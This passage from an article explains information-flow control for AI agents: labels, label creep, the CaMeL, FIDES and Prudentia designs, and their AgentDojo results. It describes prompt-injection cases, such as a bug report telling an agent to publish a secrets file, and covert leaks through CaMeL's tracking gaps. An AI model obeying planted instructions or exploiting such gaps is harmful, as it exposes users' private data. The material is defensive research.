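2. The model picks out the lines that cause the error. They come from private text, so the host labels them private too.
3. The model requests `create_issue` with those lines in the report. The rule for `create_issue` accepts only public data, so the host refuses the call.

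If a team member had dictated the same words for publication, the words would have carried the label "public" and the host would have posted them. The two calls have the same name and arguments, so no check on single calls could have told them apart without the label, which records where the words came from.

Many systems keep two labels on each piece of data. As *SPA* (2026) explains, confidentiality concerns who may receive the data, and integrity concerns how far the agent can trust it. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the labels form an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive:

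public ⊑ private, and trusted ⊑ untrusted

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. Private joined with public is private, and trusted joined with untrusted is untrusted.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an email, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

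Before each call, the host compares these labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first is an integrity check, which lets an action with consequences run only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted. This limits prompt injection. The second is a confidentiality check, which lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This limits leaks even without an attack.

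Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) applies the method to a case much like the small team's. An agent sorts bug reports on a public project, and one report contains instructions to publish a file of secrets. The model may obey and read the file, but the file's contents carry the label "private", so the software blocks the public comment whether or not the model notices the attack. The software can then ask a person whether to make an exception.

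### Why one private file affects everything after it

Software can often trace which inputs went into a result in an ordinary program, but a language model's answer may depend on anything in its context, and nobody can yet trace that influence precisely. The cautious solution is to give each answer the join of the labels on everything the model has read.

An agent that read a confidential contract in the morning couldn't report a spelling mistake on the public tracker later in the same session. The method then works like Schneider's two-state rule, except that reading a public file doesn't trigger the restriction. Researchers call the steady spread of restrictive labels "label creep".

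Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how private labels spread in groups of agents that pass data to one another. The simulation used random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, without language models, and measured the share of calls that introduced a private label or ran under one. With five working agents and tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, that share was about 5 percentage points higher when all data went through a central coordinator than when agents were linked directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered the share, as did adding agents, although the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Labels still spread in every arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower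 a label.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents. Under a policy that blocked actions based on untrusted data, none of 34 attack calls got through. But a wrong estimate can drop a label that the cautious rule would have kept, which removes a protection.

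### Keeping data out of the planner's context

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, reduce label creep by hiding some data from the model that chooses the tools. They build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and requests tool calls without reading untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. For the support request, the program might look like this:

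```
text = read_file("customer_import.csv")
lines = ask_quarantined_model("Which lines cause the error?", text)
create_issue("Import fails", lines)
```

The privileged model writes the program without seeing the file. An interpreter then runs it and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program reaches `create_issue`, the interpreter passes the call and these records to a policy, which allows or denies the call. The policy would deny this one because the lines came from a private file. It would allow a report with only the title, which came from the user's request, whereas the two-state rule would have refused both reports.

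The split between the models stops an attacker from changing which tools the program calls. Text planted in the file could still change what the quarantined model returns, and therefore what goes into a call, so the policy check is also needed to limit that effect.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps an ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context more restricted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query the quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

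That last option matters when the next step depends on what the agent reads. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. In FIDES, the planner can find out whether one does by asking the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which carries only one bit and leaves little room for a planted instruction. A policy may allow such an answer but block free text from the same email. But in CaMeL, the plan can't depend on results that arrive while it is running, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

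Neither system prevents every leak. FIDES stops private text from flowing directly into a public call, but someone who sees which calls the agent makes may still infer something about that text. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would essentially require forbidding all public actions after any private read.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. A value can reveal a secret through a step that the program skips, because the interpreter adds a label only when the step runs. The interpreter also runs inside a retry loop that CaMeL doesn't track, and each attempt can reveal one bit through whether a policy blocked it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative that labels every value and proved its central guarantee with proof-checking software.

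### The tasks these systems lose

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The attacks succeeded 152 times against a simple agent without protection. With FIDES but no policy checks they succeeded 21 times, and with the checks they never did. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes in that last case, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real attack.)

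The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Type of task | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

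The checks had lowered the simple agent's score by 42 points, and hiding data in variables recovered about 8 of them. It made performance on travel tasks worse, because most travel tools could run safely with untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled them better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

Some of the loss is unavoidable under these policies. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The policy is supposed to block this if the file might come from an attacker, because the agent can't tell a real bill from a fake one by its label alone.

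CaMeL's results also depend on its policy checks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completes half as many banking tasks with the checks on. Their own agent, which always enforces its policies, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without checks, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

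A later test of the FIDES policy was less favourable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied it through different software, again with GPT-4o, alongside a filter that removes tools the task doesn't need. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62.5% under the paper's own policy on the origin of data and 83.7% with the filter alone. This test covered the policy rather than Microsoft's complete agent, so it doesn't contradict the 50% figure, but it shows how much the result depends on the software around the policy.

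Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because they let the unprotected agent act freely, whereas a careful company would make it ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore measured the share of tasks each agent completed without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, a simple agent that had to ask about every such action completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Adding labels raised the share to 35.5%, because the agent asked only when a call broke the policy. FIDES reached 50.1%.

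Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It adds a planner that knows the policies and avoids opening variables unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for private data because whether something may be published depends too much on the situation. In the support case, a person would still have to approve the report itself.

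A blocked call also doesn't have to end the task. *APPA* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but automatically searches for another permitted way to continue. For the small team, that might mean posting the report without the customer's lines.

### Finding the rules before an accident

Labels are useful only if somebody has decided which flows to forbid. Doshi and colleagues, whose calendar agent mentioned a medical appointment in an email, propose finding these rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. It looks for harm that arises when working parts interact. For the calendar agent, the analysis has five steps:

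1. List the people affected, including the colleagues who attend the meetings.
2. Write down what each of them values, such as the user's privacy or prompt notice of a change.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as exposure of private information.
4. Identify the behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.

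The developers then turn the requirements into rules that software can check. In Doshi and colleagues' example, one rule keeps event details from anyone who isn't attending the event. It covers any information derived from those details, so it still applies if the agent rewords the appointment. Another rule requires an email to every attendee immediately after the agent changes an event.

They sort the rules into four groups: flows that the host always blocks, flows that must happen, flows that may happen without confirmation, and flows that need confirmation. A denylist can't express the required flows. Software that only blocks calls can only partly enforce them, because it can refuse other actions until the agent has sent the emails but can't write the emails itself.

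Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added. With the rules in place, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

The test shows that the rules are compatible and let the agent do its job. It included no real model or real data, so it doesn't show how a model would behave or whether data would carry the right labels. The software to enforce the rules on running agents had been planned but not built. The analysis suits an agent with one narrow purpose better than a general assistant, as Doshi and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can list every possible loss for an agent that may do anything.

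### Weighing risky sets of capabilities

A system can estimate how dangerous a combination of actions is and make the smallest change that removes the danger, rather than forbid the combination outright. *Unsafe Only in Combination* proposes one such defence, CAPSPLIT-IB.

The researchers turned existing benchmarks into sets of matched variants that differ in the capabilities involved. Comparing the variants shows whether a combination of capabilities is superadditive, meaning its risk is greater than the sum of its parts' risks. The main example is the lethal trifecta of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out.

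CAPSPLIT-IB represents each unsafe combination as a weighted hyperedge. An ordinary network edge links two points, but a hyperedge can link any number, so one hyperedge can cover all three capabilities. A list of dangerous pairs would miss an unsafe combination if every pair within it were harmless. When the model requests an unsafe call, the defence searches for the permitted repair with the lowest penalty. For the small team's bug report, removing the quoted lines might carry a lower penalty than refusing the whole report.

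The defence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded across AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn from 27.03% to 1.18%. The researchers kept AgentDyn separate while they developed the method, so they are less likely to have fitted the defence to the test.

A fall of about 96% is large, but at a 1.18% success rate an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 59 independent attempts. That rate is also an average over many attacks, so some may work much more often than others. *Unsafe Only in Combination* reports better usefulness than defences that track data flows, on tasks where the right action depends on context. But those defences prevent agents from completing so many tasks that an agent could improve on them and still complete far fewer than an unprotected agent.

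The weights also have the same weakness as a denylist. A combination that nobody has identified as dangerous has no hyperedge, and the defence can't recognise a known combination if its records don't include a new tool's capabilities.

### What the benchmarks cover

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of these results, simulates office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each attack, someone plants instructions in data that the agent reads. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about accidents such as the published API key.

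AgentDojo also makes labelling unusually easy. It came without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real team doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. Marking too few fields as untrusted lets attacks through, and marking too many makes the agent fail more tasks than it did on the benchmark.

How much these rules hinder an agent also depends on its tasks. Prudentia blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark of 84 cases on simulated websites, and never had to ask a person. But WASP's ordinary tasks are posting a comment and voting for a post, and the agent can do both without reading anything that strangers have written. In AgentDojo, more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do from the data it finds. Companies that want agents for that kind of work should expect the rules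 to hinder them more.

"No successful attacks" also counts only attacks that broke the policy. An attacker who can't make the agent send an email may still be able to spoil the contents of one it does send, for example by planting text that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues' policy allowed some such effects. A stricter policy that also required trusted contents would stop them, but then the agent couldn't forward a summary of any email from outside.

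### Tools without labels

All these systems depend on labels that somebody has to supply and keep correct. Suppose the small team has labelled its five permitted tools, and the files server then adds an unlabelled tool, `search_files`, which returns passages from private files.

In Microsoft's version of FIDES, which it released as an experimental feature in May 2026, the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Garby and colleagues' system uses the same default for unlabelled values. In the notation above, trusted and public is the lowest label, ⊥, and joining it with any other label ℓ changes nothing:

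ℓ ⊔ ⊥ = ℓ

The customer's bank details would therefore enter the context without changing its label, and `create_issue` would publish them. The system has become a denylist of labelled sources, and the new tool bypasses it just as `replace_file` bypassed the team's original rules.

The opposite default gives unlabelled data the highest label, ⊤, which means untrusted and private. Combining any label with ⊤ gives ⊤ (ℓ ⊔ ⊤ = ⊤), so everything derived from that data stays restricted until someone reviews the tool. A tool that sends data out must also be restricted by default, accepting only trusted, public data. The table compares the two approaches.

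| New tool without a label | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| `search_files`, which returns private text | The agent can publish the text | The host refuses to publish the text |
| `fetch_page`, which sends an address to a website | The address can contain private text | The address can contain only trusted, public text |
| `get_weather`, which returns a forecast | The agent works as usual | The agent can't post publicly after reading the forecast |

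As the last row shows, one harmless tool can disable public posting for the rest of a session under the restrictive default, which is probably why developers prefer the permissive default while they are trying out a system. Microsoft has asked its users whether it should treat unlabelled data as untrusted. The restrictive default is safer for a team with private data, and hiding results in variables makes it less disruptive, because the forecast then affects the planner's context only if the planner opens the variable.

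Servers could supply the labels. Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require every server to declare its tools' capabilities, how confidential their data is and how far a client can trust their output. A server could declare "unsure", and the host would then ask the user. But a malicious operator can declare a false label as easily as a false hint, so they suggest certification, or limiting companies to trusted vendors.

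In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to add flow rules to existing agents and servers without changing either. A program between the agent and the server attaches to each value a list of places it may go, and a value made by combining two others may go only to places on both lists. The paper claims protection only if the tools' declarations are trustworthy and the program can observe the data as it moves.

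A correct label can also become wrong when a server is updated. Suppose the tracker's operator changes `list_issues` to also return reports from the team's private project. The team had labelled the tool's output as public, so the agent could now quote a confidential report in a public one. If the update changed the tool's definition, a host that pins definitions could detect the change and return the tool to the restrictive default until someone checked the label. If only the code changed, the old label would remain. The team can reduce this risk by labelling data according to what the server's account can access, so everything from an account with access to the private project counts as private.

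Labels on a tool's output don't control what the server does with the tool's input. If an update makes `read_file` send a copy of each file to an outside address, the leak happens inside the server, before the host has anything to label. Adam and colleagues give a milder example, a tool that writes files as described but also reports the size of each one to a metrics service. They propose using software to analyse the tool's code, list everything it can do to files and networks, and check that the developer has placed sandboxes around those operations. The host would then compare this list with the user's policy, without relying on the tool's description. In a first test on one real server, the analysis found operations that no sandbox covered. The method requires the code and the developer's cooperation, and for a remote server it also requires proof that the operator is running the analysed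 code.
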